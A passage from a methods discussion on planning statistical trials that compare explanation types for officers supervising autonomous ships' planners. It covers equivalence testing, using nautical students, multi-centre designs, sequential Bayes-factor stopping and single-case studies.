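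To show that two explanation types are practically equivalent, researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first specify the smallest difference that would matter, $\Delta$. They then test, separately for each direction, whether the data rule out a difference of $\Delta$ or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, they can treat the types as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

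Suppose a shipping company decides that a difference of less than 10 percentage points wouldn't affect its choice between contrastive text and a chat window. An interval from −4 to 8 would establish equivalence, but one from −9 to 13 would not, because it includes differences above 10 points. The difference is not significant in either case. On the rough estimate above, the Delft study could establish equivalence only if a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations were too small to matter.

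Choosing $\Delta$ is a practical judgement. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where researchers use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale because patients report feeling slightly better at that point. A shipping company could ask how many extra missed faults it would accept in return for an interface that is simpler to build and check.

A trial may need more experts than the company can afford. The company can choose the text over the chat window if the text is not much worse, so a one-sided test is enough. If officers catch 70% of faults with both types, ruling out a 10-point disadvantage for the text takes about 260 independent decisions about faults per condition. Few teams could collect that many from professional officers. A team that cannot should report the confidence interval and say that it is choosing the text because it is simpler,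 without proof that it is as safe.

### Students in place of officers

Nautical students, such as the seven in the bridge-simulator study by Madsen and colleagues, are easier to recruit than certified officers and cost less. Those near the end of their training know the COLREGs and the equipment, and are similar to the junior officers who might one day supervise autonomous ships. The earlier finding that students and experts in nuclear control-room studies experienced comparable demands also supports using students to test workload.

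The case against using students is that explanations may affect them differently. An experienced officer can often see why a turn makes sense without reading the reasons, whereas a student might learn the reason from the text and so gain more from it. A student might also accept a plausible reason that an officer could see doesn't fit the traffic.

Evidence on how much background matters is mixed. According to Peters and Carman, studies have repeatedly found that people with a technical background, such as in computer science or AI, respond differently to explanations. Such a background reflects knowledge of the technology more than knowledge of the work, but students and older captains may well differ in both. The Antwerp survey described earlier found no significant link between sea experience and trust, but it didn't test whether experience helps people resist bad advice.

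Pooling officers and students can hide the officers' result, which is the one that matters. If contrastive text raises correct decisions by 5 points for 24 officers and by 20 points for 48 students, the average gain is 15 points, three times the officers' gain. A team also can't rely on a statistical test to reveal a gap between the two groups' gains. With 36 officers and 36 students in a paired trial, and a standard deviation of 20 points in each group's differences, the trial would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

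Students are therefore most useful for preparing the trial. They can find confusing labels, show how long training takes and test whether the chat software answers correctly. If a team also includes them in the main comparison, it should report their results separately and base its conclusions about officers on the officers' results. Madsen and colleagues sometimes call their participants "navigators", so a reader who skips the methods could think they were all qualified.

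### Sharing a trial between simulator centres

Four centres that each test 12 officers would give a trial 48 officers in total. Every centre has to run every explanation type and assign its own officers to them at random. If one centre tested only the text and another only the chat window, differences in the simulators, instructors or local officers would look like effects of the explanations. The centres also need the same software version, training standard, briefing and scoring rules.

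The centres don't all need to use the same encounters. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new materials as well as new participants, so that the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original set. With the invented values used above, the smallest difference four centres could reliably detect would be 20.1 points if they shared the same eight encounters, and 15.4 points if each used eight of its own.

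With local encounters, Norwegian officers might judge fjord traffic while officers elsewhere judge open-water crossings. The explanation's effect could then vary between centres, and nobody could tell whether the officers or the encounters were responsible. Judd and colleagues advise treating such ready-made groups as a sample. The number of centres then also limits power, and four is very few. It would be better to write all 32 encounters to one specification and distribute them at random. Including the same two or three encounters at every centre would show whether officers in different places respond alike.

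### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A team can also recruit officers in batches and stop as soon as the answer is clear, but not with an ordinary significance test. If the team tests the data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

One alternative is a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Suppose each officer judges one faulty proposal with the trajectory display and another with contrastive text. Officers who catch both or neither don't show which type is better. Of the $n$ who catch only one, let $k$ catch the one with the text. If the types are equally good, each of these officers is equally likely to favour either. If the alternative hypothesis treats every possible rate as equally likely, the Bayes factor in its favour is

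$$BF = \frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 11 officers each catch only one of the two faults, and for 10 of them it is the fault they saw with the text, the Bayes factor is 15.5. The data are then about 15 times as probable if the explanation types differ as if they do not. A team might stop when the factor rises above 10 or falls below one tenth, or when no more officers are available. Recruiting in batches of six would also balance the order of three conditions.

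The savings are largest when the difference is large. With rates of 60% and 85% and a correlation of 0.3, about a third of officers catch only one fault, so a trial would need about 34 officers to find 11 who do, about as many as a fixed trial. Evidence that the types are equal accumulates far more slowly. Even with an even split, the factor doesn't fall below one tenth until 156 officers have caught only one fault. If officers catch 70% of faults with both types, the trial would need more than 500 officers to reach that point. A team that defines the alternative as a large difference could reach it sooner, but must choose that definition before seeing any data.

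Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian analyses need adjusting when a team checks its results repeatedly during a trial. A Bayes factor means the same thing whenever the team stops, but the stopping rule affects the chance of stopping on a misleading result. The team should simulate its stopping rule in advance and report how often the rule would lead to the wrong conclusion. It should also expect trials that stop early to overestimate the benefit, because a run of lucky results can trigger the stop.

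### Studying a few officers closely

When a company has only a few supervisors, the team can study each of them over many sessions. One supervisor might complete ten sessions, five with the display and five with the text, in an order chosen at random from the 252 possible. If every text session goes better than every display session, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 252, so the trial can provide strong evidence about a single person.

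In some simulations, testing fewer people over more sessions gives more statistical power. *Balance of power*, which concerns effects that rise and fall in a regular cycle, compared 30 simulated participants with one session each to 15 with two sessions each. For a moderate effect, power rose from 22.5% to 33.8%. Ten participants with three sessions each gave even more power. This works when individual measurements are noisy but people respond in similar ways. If explanations help some officers and hinder others, extra sessions can't make up for having fewer people.

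Long studies also give officers more time to learn how the planner works, so carry-over between the display and the text becomes more likely.

The conclusion applies with confidence only to the people in the study. Even if the text clearly helps each of four officers, the 95% interval for the share of all officers it would help runs from about 40% to 100%. This matters much less to a company whose remote operations centre employs only those four, because it has tested everyone whose decisions it currently depends on. Lakens lists measuring the entire population as another justification for a sample size.
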